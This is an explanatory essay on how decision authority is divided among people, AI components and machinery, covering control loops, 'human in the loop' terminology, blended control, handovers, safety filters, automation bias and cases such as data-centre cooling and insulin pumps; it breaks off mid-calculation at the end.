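# Who decides when people, AI and physical machinery act as one system?

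## What are these systems, and what does it mean to decide in one?

A hybrid system is a set of people, AI components and physical machinery coupled so that an action depends on more than one of them. Robotaxis with remote staff, insulin pumps that adjust their own dose, missile batteries and chemical plants can all fit this description. Research on such systems began long before present AI, in control engineering and the study of automation. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI extends this work without overturning it. Their example is a heating system run by a neural network, where the user may not know when or why the heater will come on. This is an old complaint about automation, and an opaque program makes the problem worse.

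One example is a chemical plant where cooling water carries away the heat from a reaction in a vessel. Sensors report the vessel's temperature every second. An AI component, trained on years of the plant's records, predicts how the temperature will change and displays a recommendation on a control room screen to open the cooling valve to 50 percent. The operator, the person the plant has assigned to run and supervise the reactor on that shift, reads it and clicks "approve". A motor then opens the valve. The motor and valve are actuators, devices that turn a command into physical action. Brakes, pumps and missile launchers are also actuators. If the operator had refused the recommendation or stopped the valve halfway, that would have been an override.

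The operator probably did not work out the 50 percent figure or choose the temperature that the plant is set to hold, and may not have noticed that anything needed doing until the message appeared. It is still natural to say that the operator decided to open the valve.

### The feedback loop

Control engineers describe a system like this as a loop. One part measures the state of the world, another compares the measurement with a goal, and a third acts to reduce the difference. The next measurement then picks up the effect of that action. Schrills and Franke call the three parts input, reference and output, and illustrate them with an industrial oven. A technician reads the thermometer, keeps a target temperature in mind, and turns dials or opens vents until the reading matches the target. An automatic controller can do the same job with a sensor, a stored target (the "setpoint") and a heater.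 Both loops have the same three parts, so one can ask whether a person or a machine performs each part.

For the reactor, a very simple controller might follow this rule:

valve opening (%) = 30 + 5 × (measured temperature − target temperature)

With a target of 180 °C and a reading of 184 °C, the rule opens the valve to 50 percent (30 + 5 × 4). The cooling water lowers the temperature, so the next reading is lower and the valve closes a little. Someone chose the 30, the 5 and the 180. If an engineer lowers the target to 178 °C, the same reading opens the valve to 60 percent, and the engineer has changed every later movement of the valve without having to be present. An AI component replaces the formula with something learned from data and much harder to understand, but it still uses a goal and a measurement.

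*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the loop into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. In the imaginary plant, the sensors acquire information, the AI analyses it, the AI and the operator share the choice of action, and the motor implements it. Another plant might send a worker to read a gauge and type in the number, let the AI recommend a valve opening, and have the worker turn the valve by hand. The second plant looks far less automated, but its AI could have just as large a part in choosing how far to open the valve.

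In the early functions, software usually filters noise and discards outliers before a temperature appears on the operator's screen. Schrills and Franke point out that this processing may shape a system's behaviour as much as the decision that follows it. If the software discards one sensor's high reading as a fault, the operator sees a normal temperature and never considers whether the reactor needs cooling.

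### In, on and out of the loop

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) compares two general arrangements with standard names, supervisory control and shared control. Under supervisory control, a person sets high-level goals, monitors the machine and intervenes only if necessary. The reactor would run this way if the operator typed in a target temperature and the valve then adjusted itself all day. Under shared control, human and machine commands combine, or alternate, to produce one action. A crane driver shares control when steering with a joystick while software damps the swing of the load, because the driver's and the software's commands together determine the hook's path.

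Another set of terms describes whether an action needs a person's permission. With a human in the loop, the action goes ahead only if a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it goes ahead without anyone having the chance to authorise or stop it. In practice, the first two differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. In the plant as described, the valve stays shut if the operator doesn't respond. If the engineers changed one setting so that each recommendation took effect after thirty seconds unless somebody objected, the valve would open. Which default is safer depends on what is being controlled. A cooling valve that waits for approval may let the reactor overheat if the operator has run off to deal with a leak, whereas most people would want a missile launcher to wait.

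These terms look precise, and governments rely heavily on them. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces them to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The number of categories has since grown, and a training card for British defence scientists, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, lists six. Besides in, on and out, a person can be "over" the loop, with strategic oversight but little detailed control; "beside" it, working in partnership with the machine; or "after" it, reviewing what has already happened.

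Whether a person is in the loop depends on which task the loop covers. One example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and computes an intercept course. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the guidance to the target.

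Official definitions differ, so they do not settle the matter. The card reserves "in the loop" for systems that need human input at every stage. American policy is looser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a summary for members of the US Congress, "in the loop" covers weapons that engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles that complete the attack autonomously. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, would place a person who merely gives the initial order out of the loop. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it considered the supervision too limited to matter.

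Human control can become less direct in the same way in a civilian setting such as the reactor. The operator might approve each opening of the valve. The operator might instead authorise, at the start of the shift, any opening that keeps the vessel between 175 and 185 °C, which resembles picking a group of targets and leaving the rest to the weapon. Or an engineer might have written the rules last year, with nobody on shift involved. In all three cases the valve moves because of a human choice, so anyone who defines the loop broadly enough can claim that a human is in it.

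DiNapoli, a military lawyer in the US Army, concludes that the Defense Department should stop using the phrase "in the loop". He makes a similar point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. He also objects that the phrase sets no threshold for how much involvement counts, and that it draws attention away from choices people made earlier, in design and planning. The British card makes the milder proposal that people say exactly which loop they mean. That works well enough for the missile and the cruise control, but it still sets no threshold. Even if the loop is specified as one opening of the valve, the operator is "in the loop" whether they click after half a second or after ten minutes of study.

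### Five questions in place of one

Where the human stands is therefore a poor guide to who decides, and it is more useful to break the decision into parts. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) distinguishes monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, each of which designers can give to the person, the computer or both. Monitoring informs the decision but is not itself a choice about the valve, so we replace it with setting the goal, and we add the power to stop the action. This gives five questions: who sets the goal, who generates the options, who selects one, who implements it and who can stop it. The answers for the valve are rather different from one another.

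1. Who sets the goal? The plant's engineers and managers did, when they fixed the target at 180 °C and settled how much safety margin to trade for output. The operator inherits the target. So does the AI, whose developers also chose what it would learn to predict and which results would count as good.

2. Who produces the options? The AI does, and it puts exactly one on the screen. The operator might have thought of slowing the flow of ingredients into the vessel instead, but that option does not appear, and somebody in a hurry may never consider it.

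3. Who selects? On paper, the operator. In substance the AI has already done most of the selecting by reducing many possible openings to one, and the operator chooses between that one and nothing. If the screen showed three openings with their predicted temperatures, the same click would carry more of the choice.

4. Who can veto? The operator can, by not clicking, provided there is time to think and some independent reason for doubt. There may be others. Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down past a fixed limit whatever anyone has approved, and a maintenance worker can lock a valve in place.

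5. Who carries the action out? The motor does, on a signal from the control system. If the motor jams, a worker may have to go and turn the valve by hand, and that worker then has a practical veto which no organisation chart mentions.

These distinctions had measurable effects in the 1999 experiment, which gave thirty people a simulated control task, varied which jobs the person and the computer did, and made the automation fail several times. Automating implementation helped performance most while everything worked, but people who had no part in implementation recovered worse after a failure. When the computer did the selecting, people reported lower workload and understood the situation better, though performance rose only slightly. Results were worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This was one simulation with a small group, so the ranking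 may not carry over to a real control room. Still, it is decent evidence that the effects of automation depend on which jobs the computer takes, and not just on how much is automated.

### Authority, role and causal influence

"Control" can mean several things, even when applied to one person. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They used a small model to show why a person can have one without the other.

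In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who has learned picks her own favourite. A superior who has not learned approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because at least one of the alternatives would be disastrous and his recommendation is, on average, good for her. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

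*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

where *B* is what she gains from her favourite project and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the fraction of that gain she can expect when he gets his.

In this analogy, the operator is the superior and the AI is the subordinate. For example, the operator might work out the right valve opening independently in 10 percent of cases, while the AI has a usable recommendation in 95 percent and *α* is 0.9. The AI's recommendation then settles 95 percent of the cases the operator can't work out, or about 86 percent of all cases, although the operator keeps the right to refuse every recommendation. The operator's expected gain is about 0.87*B*, compared with 0.1*B* if the operator refused every recommendation without checking it. Approving without checking can therefore be sensible, and Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency give the subordinate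 more real authority. The analogy is limited because their subordinate has a career and private interests, which a valve-control program lacks. Here, *α* can instead stand for how closely the objective that the developers gave the AI matches what the plant needs.

Douer and Meyer divide responsibility in a similar way. Role responsibility consists of the duties that an organisation assigns to a person, who must answer for them. Causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They give three reasons why someone may have a lot of role responsibility but little causal responsibility. The person may lack the authority that the role requires, which researchers call a responsibility-authority double bind. The person may have the authority, but the system may be too opaque to control. Or the person may be free to override anything, but chance and the machine's own behaviour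 may mean that the overrides have only a minor effect on the outcome.

The operator at the valve can easily end up in the last position. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations in a year and the operator rejects 20. If in 17 of those cases the AI adjusts its next recommendation and the reactor ends up where it would have been anyway, the operator has changed the outcome three times.

The operator caused every approved opening in the sense that no valve moved without a click. But a device that pressed "approve" every time would also have been necessary for every opening, and it would have produced the same result in 997 cases out of 1,000. Causal responsibility in the useful sense concerns how far the outcome depended on what this person noticed and judged, and Douer and Meyer have built a numerical measure on that idea. A low figure does not prove carelessness, because an attentive operator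 working with an excellent machine would also have little to change. Throughout the year, the operator still had formal authority over all 1,000 openings and the assigned duty to get them right, and the law may assign blame accordingly.

People without authority can also affect what the system does. If the plant used the simple rule given earlier, a contractor who left the temperature probe reading three degrees low would have made the valve open 15 percentage points less than it should at each reading. That contractor had no authority over the valve and no duties in the control room.

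## How is control divided between the person and the AI?

Designers can fix in advance which jobs the person does and which the machine does. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes three more flexible schemes. Control can switch between the two at particular moments, they can work at the same time on separate parts of a task, or software can continuously mix their commands into one. Designers can also combine these schemes and limit what either party may command.

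### Blended commands

With blending, the actuator receives a weighted average of two commands:

u = a × u(human) + (1 − a) × u(machine)

Here *u* is the command that reaches the actuator, and *a* ranges from 0, where the machine has full control, to 1, where the person does.

Suppose a car is passing a parked lorry. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left, while the car's program would steer only 2 degrees left. If *a*, the weight given to the driver's steering, is 0.5, the car steers 6 degrees left. If *a* is 0.25, it steers 4 degrees. The driver does the same thing both times, so whoever sets *a* helps decide how far the car turns.

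An engineer can fix it permanently, but in many designs software adjusts it as the system runs. According to Farhadi and colleagues, the adjustment may depend on how close an obstacle is, or on how confident the software is about what the person is trying to do. More confidence usually means more weight for the machine. Hu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles*, propose a steering rule that relieves the driver when the two parties agree and favours the driver when they conflict:

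machine's weight = 0.5 + κ × agreement score

The score is the product of the two steering angles, summed over a short recent period, and κ is a constant that the engineers choose. If κ is 0.01 and the driver and the machine both hold their angles for one second, the lorry example gives a score of 10 × 2 = 20. The machine's weight is then 0.7, and the car steers 4.4 degrees left. If the machine had been steering 2 degrees right, the score would be −20, the driver's weight would rise to 0.7, and the car would steer 6.4 degrees left.

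Now suppose a child steps into the road. The program fails to detect the child and keeps steering 2 degrees left, while the driver turns the wheel twice as far as before, to 20 degrees. After a second the score is 40, the machine's weight is 0.9, and the car steers only 3.8 degrees. Turning the wheel further has made the car turn less, because the formula counts any two commands in the same direction as agreement, however far apart they are. The numbers here are invented, and Hu and colleagues tested their controller in simulation, using a mathematical model of the driver, so the example shows a weakness in the formula that cars on the road may not have.

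Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, measure agreement differently. Their system helps a person steer a robot arm remotely, and it gives the machine less weight as the distance between the person's and the machine's commanded positions grows. A similar rule in the car would have given the driver more control when the child stepped out. Both rules follow the sensible principle that the human should get more say in a disagreement, but they can give opposite results. Under either rule, the person affects *a* only through a formula that somebody else wrote.

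Other designs estimate how the person thinks. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) use a small set of models of human behaviour, ranging from a person who ignores the robot to people who anticipate its moves to varying degrees. During the task, software compares what the system does with what each model predicts, calculates how probable each model is, and uses those probabilities to set the robot's help. A wrong model can make the help mistimed or too strong, and the method cannot identify behaviour unlike any of its models. The evidence so far comes from simulations.

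It also matters whether the person can feel the machine's contribution. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching racing drivers, a motor twists the steering wheel while the driver turns it, and the two torques together determine the steering. The driver can therefore feel what the machine is doing and push against it. The motor can also apply a torque that ideally cancels the driver's, which gives the machine full control while the driver is still pushing on the wheel. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) also uses two torques. It shifts authority during a takeover by raising one party's weight in the controller's calculations and lowering the other's.

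Averaging can also produce an action that nobody chose. If the driver swerves 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the program swerves 10 degrees right, averaging the two equally sends the car straight into it, even though both had decided to avoid it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) includes a proof that simple blending is not the best policy when the person or the machine has several distinct good routes, although it works well when their choices are close together. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) searched simulated situations and found such collisions even when the simulated human was almost perfect.

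### Handovers

One remedy is to switch control between the person and the AI instead of mixing their commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending in which one side has all the weight. The question of who sets *a* then becomes who can switch it between 0 and 1.

*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models the division of control between a person and an AI as a game, and *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) develops the model further. Exactly one party controls the system at each step, and each party can either signal for a change or do nothing.

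| In control now | Who signals for a change | In control next |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Nobody, or only one party | Human |
| Human | Both | Machine |
| Machine | Nobody, or only the machine | Machine |
| Machine | Only the human | Human with probability *p*, otherwise machine |
| Machine | Both | Human |

The machine cannot take control from a person who wants to keep it, or hand control to a person who isn't responding. Only the person can take control without the other's agreement, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. In the 2026 version, *p* reflects obstacles such as a slow interface or a system design that hinders the override.

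The human and the machine both act to minimise the same total cost. Let *D* be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in charge, *h* the human's cost of signalling (such as attention and the risk of a bad transition), and *m* the machine's equivalent cost. An attempted override costs *h* and saves *D* with probability *p*, so it is better than doing nothing when *p* × *D* is greater than *h*. An agreed handover costs *h* + *m* but always works.

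In the main numerical example, *h* is 0.35 and *m* is 0.2. If *D* is 0.8, doing nothing gives a loss of 0.8 and an agreed handover gives a loss of 0.55. When the probability *p* that an override works is 0.5, attempting one gives an expected loss of 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75, so the agreed handover is better. When *p* is 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.43, and overriding is the best choice. With these values of *h* and *m*, overriding can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *m*), or about 0.636. In the simulation, overriding became worthwhile only when *p* reached about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of the 40 steps.

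This is a neat result about unreliable override buttons, but it depends on the machine cooperating whenever a handover would help. People often want to override a machine because it has misjudged the situation, and that same misjudgment may keep it from cooperating. *Flip-Team* lists shared interests as a limitation of the model and leaves private information to future work. *Flip Co-op* includes a version where the two parties' aims differ somewhat, but it assumes that overrides always work, and its solution requires both parties to place the same value on one of them having control rather than the other. They can disagree about the cost of a takeover, but not about how much better the human would drive, which seems the more important disagreement.

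The 2026 paper also simulates a car keeping to its lane at 15 metres per second. The "human" in this simulation is a steering formula that corrects errors more aggressively than the machine's formula. Compared with leaving the machine in control throughout, the best switching policy, starting with the machine in control, reduced a measure of worst-case cost by 18.65 percent. Leaving the human in control throughout reduced it by almost as much, 17.64 percent. The simulation illustrates how the method works and is not evidence that people drive better.

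### Limits on what a person can command

Software can also leave the person in charge but limit the effect of their commands. Engineers call such software a safety filter. If a driver steers 20 degrees and the limit at that speed is 12, the car steers 12. The software might also cancel a command, for example by ignoring the accelerator when there is a wall ahead. Some aircraft systems overrule pilots in similar ways.

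Guler and colleagues put their filter after the blend because two safe commands can add up to an unsafe one. The filter measures the distance from the robot arm to the nearest obstacle, subtracts a safety margin, and lets each movement use up only part of what remains. In a simplified version with a limit of half, an arm with 10 centimetres to spare may move at most 5 centimetres closer in one step, then 2.5 in the next. The arm slows as it approaches the margin and never crosses it. The real filter works only to within a numerical tolerance, so the guarantee is approximate.

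The filter applies to the combined command, whoever contributed to it. A person with *a* set to 1 still could not move the arm through the margin, so the weight alone does not measure how much control someone has. That also depends on the size of the margin, which the designers chose.

People do not necessarily resent this. In a virtual reality study by Guler and colleagues, ten participants compared shared control with controlling the arm unaided. They reported more trust and less interference with the filter in place, and generally preferred shared control with it. The sample was small, however, and people can feel in control without having it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a larger study, in which 83 people drove in a racing simulator, that compared a filter that changes the driver's action as little as possible with another filter and with no help. The unassisted group served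 partly to measure the effect of merely believing that an AI might be helping.

### The human as an oracle

Blends, handovers and filters are easiest to describe for continuous movement. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a more general classification, covering any program that uses human input. They treat the human as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is a black box that a program can consult while it runs. The program writes down a question, the oracle replaces it with an answer, and the program continues.

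Chiodo and colleagues call a program's query to a human "real" if the computation can branch on the human's answer and the branches can lead to more than one output. The human can also stop the program at any query, but stopping does not count as a second output. This distinction gives three types of system, which they illustrate with a program that plans a route for a driver.

- **Trivial monitoring.** No query is real, so the human can only let the program finish or stop it. The driver enters a start and a destination, the program shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
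- **Endpoint action.** The program asks one real query at the end, and the answer is the output. The driver chooses from several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient".
- **Involved interaction.** The program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the program asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end up suggesting a train, or another day closer to the sibling's birthday.

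In the chemical plant described earlier, an operator who approves or refuses a single recommended valve opening is doing trivial monitoring. The classification is the same whether the valve waits for the operator's click ("in the loop") or opens after thirty seconds unless somebody objects ("on the loop"). If the operator could choose among three openings, the same click would be an endpoint action.

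Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial" as a technical term, and they acknowledge that the power to stop a program may be crucial for safety. But the definition fits physical systems less well than it fits route planners. A program that stops produces no output, while a reactor keeps getting hotter if its valve stays shut. Stopping a machine is often an action with its own consequences, and a classification that doesn't count it will understate the influence of a person who can do nothing else.

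Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction. Their mathematical reason is that a program that can consult the same person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that must finish as soon as it gets an answer. In practice, the person also has more opportunities to bring in values and notice mistakes before the final output, and the program has to express its intermediate steps in a form that a human can understand. They expect trivial monitoring to be especially vulnerable to fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, instead of other evidence. These arguments are about what a design makes possible, and the researchers do not measure whether people take advantage of it. They also warn that long interactions can tire people and that many small exchanges may change the output very little. When a car is about to hit something,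 there is no time for repeated exchanges.

Involved interaction is also less predictable. Every real query adds branches, so ten yes-or-no questions can lead a program down 1,024 paths. If the number of questions isn't fixed, nobody can list the paths in advance. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable, because the human influence that makes a system more powerful also makes it harder to predict.

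They admit that real systems are difficult to classify. Showing that a human is somewhere in the process is fairly easy, but showing how much the human will have to contribute means ruling out other ways the program could run. A program might ask a person to add 1 and 1, which it could do itself, or it might ask for a serious judgement and then ignore the answer. Either could look like proper consultation on a screen. The abstract classes can also hide practical differences. For a computer, twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are equivalent to one question with about a million possible answers, but a driver could use only the first version. Auditors would therefore need to check what the software does with each answer and whether a person could reasonably give one.

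### Data-centre cooling

Google has changed how people and AI divide control of its data centres. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. The engineers had trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict energy efficiency. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the building within its limits. In a live test, the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent.

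At first, staff at Google's data centres vetted the AI's cooling recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without it. Google then let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions, discards those in which it has low confidence, and selects the ones that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checks these actions against its own limits and carries them out.

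Software therefore took over two jobs from people, making the final choice of each action and carrying it out. The AI's choices now took effect unless somebody intervened, whereas its earlier recommendations had no effect unless a member of staff acted on them. It made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, so staff were unlikely to consider each one carefully. Operators could still define safety limits and leave AI control at any time, and the goal of saving energy was still Google's.

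Gamble and Gao write that the operators are "always in control". That fairly describes their authority, but the AI was choosing the actions, and some of its choices surprised the staff. One operator was amazed that it had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. When the building left AI control, it went back to the older automatic rules, which other people had written, and no person took over the pumps.

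The savings were about 12 percent when direct control began and about 30 percent nine months later. The earlier figure of 40 percent, from 2016, does not show that human vetting worked better, because it came from a test and Google had given the direct-control system narrower limits for safety. Google may have changed the arrangement since 2018.

### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin. Without automation, they have to measure their blood glucose, work out a dose and inject it or program a pump. A closed-loop system takes over much of this work by connecting a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm.

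*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a research system in which a phone app calculates a small insulin dose every five minutes, aiming to keep glucose between 90 and 120 milligrams per decilitre during the day and between 100 and 120 at night. Nobody approves these doses. Before a meal, however, the patient has to work out a larger dose with the system's calculator and command the pump to deliver it. If the patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a meal of 60 grams calls for 6 units, but if the patient guesses 40 grams, the pump delivers only 4. When glucose is above 150, the patient can add a correction to the meal dose, but the system caps the correction at 2 units.

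The patient and the machine work on separate parts of one task. The machine now monitors glucose and gives routine doses, while the patient still has to announce meals because the sensor cannot detect their effect in time. If the patient forgets, the system does not deliver the meal dose and glucose can rise too high. The algorithm calculates its small doses from glucose readings, so it can respond only once the food has begun to affect them.

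This looks like what Chiodo and colleagues call involved interaction, because they count human input that the program did not prompt, and a patient can change the insulin delivery any number of times a day. The data-centre operators of 2018 were much closer to trivial monitoring once they had defined the limits. A patient may therefore have more influence over what the machine does next than a professional in a control room does.

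In early 2026, users of closed-loop insulin systems such as Medtronic's still had to report that they had eaten and estimate how much, according to Ngabonziza and colleagues. The researchers are trying to detect unannounced meals by turning glucose and insulin records into images and training a program to recognise meals in them. They propose using the detector to send alerts. Their data covered only 55 snacks eaten by five patients, which is very little for a medical device. If a later version could also order the dose, patients would no longer have to announce meals, but a false detection would deliver insulin for food they had not eaten and could push their glucose dangerously low.

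## Why might the person who approves an action not be the one who decides it?

Many people who approve a machine's actions get nearly all their information about the situation from the machine, unlike a patient who tells an insulin pump about a meal it could not yet have detected. These people may also have only a few seconds, one option to consider and a good reason to agree with it. They still have the right to decide, but these conditions largely determine what they decide.

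### Depending on the machine for information

To check a recommendation, a person needs some evidence that wasn't used to make it. If a reactor's temperature probe sticks at 180 °C while the vessel gets hotter, the AI will recommend leaving the valve alone, and the operator's screen, which relies on the same probe, will show no reason to refuse. A second probe with its own display could show the operator that the first reading is wrong.

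*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article on industrial control, points out that a controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller keeps opening the valve wider, and the temperature stays normal. The operator may not see the problem until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb, and by then there is much less left to decide.

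People also neglect evidence that they do have. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants monitored the instruments unaided, while others had a computer that also monitored the instruments and gave advice. The instruments were always right, and the computer almost always was. The unaided participants did better at monitoring. Those with the computer missed problems because it gave no alert (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice despite better evidence (errors of commission). Researchers still use these two terms to describe automation bias.

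When an operator makes an error of omission, there is no approval to examine. If an alarm doesn't sound and nobody acts, whoever chose the alarm's settings has in effect decided that no action was needed.

Both kinds of error also occur in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that people reading scans became much less accurate when an AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. The studies were small or used simulated conditions, so they do not show how often this happens in a clinic.

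### Why people monitor badly

Bainbridge's article is mostly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Two of these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she thought people were badly placed to do either.

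One difficulty with monitoring is staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

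Even an operator who never got bored could not check each decision as it happens, because the computer takes more factors into account and works faster than a person can. The company installed it because it makes these decisions better. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is not clear what the operator should base that verdict on.

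This conclusion seems too strong for some systems. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a person may have information that the computer lacks. Someone who could not calculate the best cooling plan for a data centre can still see that a room is flooding. Her argument applies best where the operator has the same data as the machine and less ability to use it.

Good automation can make monitoring worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. It is reasonable to check less when a machine is nearly always right, but then the operator is no longer looking when a rare failure happens. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because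 they would lose trust in it. That is a difficulty for tests that deliberately place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the machine's recommendations.

### How the machine frames the choice

The reactor's operator sees a single recommended valve opening, and the wording of the message, "Open the cooling valve to 50 percent?", narrows the choice further by mentioning only the valve. If the operator had instead read that the vessel was warming, they might have asked why and found that a colleague had added too much of an ingredient.

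Giving an operator more options helps only if the right one is among them. Suppose a power line is overloaded and software shows the operator three ways to reroute the electricity. The operator compares them carefully and picks the best, but none involves asking a large factory to use less power for an hour, which would have been cheaper and safer. In the classification by Chiodo and colleagues, this is still an endpoint action because a person makes a real choice at the end, even though the software excluded the best option and the operator may never find out.

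An AI can also change the standards people apply. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes three experiments in which people classified images, some of them with help from an AI that made a systematic error. In the third experiment, people who had used the biased AI continued to make its error after the help stopped, and extended it to ambiguous images. One explanation in the article is that the AI's recommendations had taught them a new rule for classifying the images. If so, a person can still apply the AI's rule when deciding alone. The task was artificial, though, and people with years of experience in a real job may hold on to their own standards more firmly.

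### Too little time, or too many decisions

An operator who receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the operator can check 48 of them, or one in five, and has to approve or refuse the other 192 unchecked. The managers who set the staffing level have therefore decided how many recommendations anyone will check. The same arithmetic applies to officers who approve military targets.

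Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this kind of decision, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their answer.

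People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, they did so about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds than in easier ones. This supports the idea that pressure increases reliance on a machine, but the effect is small. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time.

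People under pressure sometimes take over decisions instead of deferring to the computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 article by Sinaiko, who found that people were willing to let a computer do most of the task assignment when the workload was light, but "much more often stepped in" when it was heavy. They may have trusted the computer only when mistakes had minor consequences. Bainbridge also describes a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's advice as well.

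### When agreeing is easier than refusing

An operator usually needs a reason and an alternative to refuse a recommendation, but can approve it with one click. Refusing also carries more personal risk. If the operator overrides a correct recommendation and the reactor is damaged, the records will show that they ignored good advice, whereas if they approve a bad one, part of the blame can go to the software. An operator with only slight doubts could sensibly decide that refusing isn't worth the risk.

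The default matters too. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A cautious person might therefore let a valve open when the system acts unless stopped (on the loop), but leave it shut when the system needs approval (in the loop). This is an inference from general research on blame, which did not study people operating valves.

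*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily people defer to a machine that disagrees with them. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which group it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

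In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent initially to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answers in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. People who kept their answers after the robot disagreed also became less confident in them.

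Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust" the AI. The numbers do show harmful deference, but the participants had a better excuse than this suggests. Suppose a person is right 72 percent of the time and a robot is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, there are two possibilities:

- The robot is right and the person is wrong: 0.90 × 0.28 = 0.252
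- The person is right and the robot is wrong: 0.72 × 0.10 = 0.072

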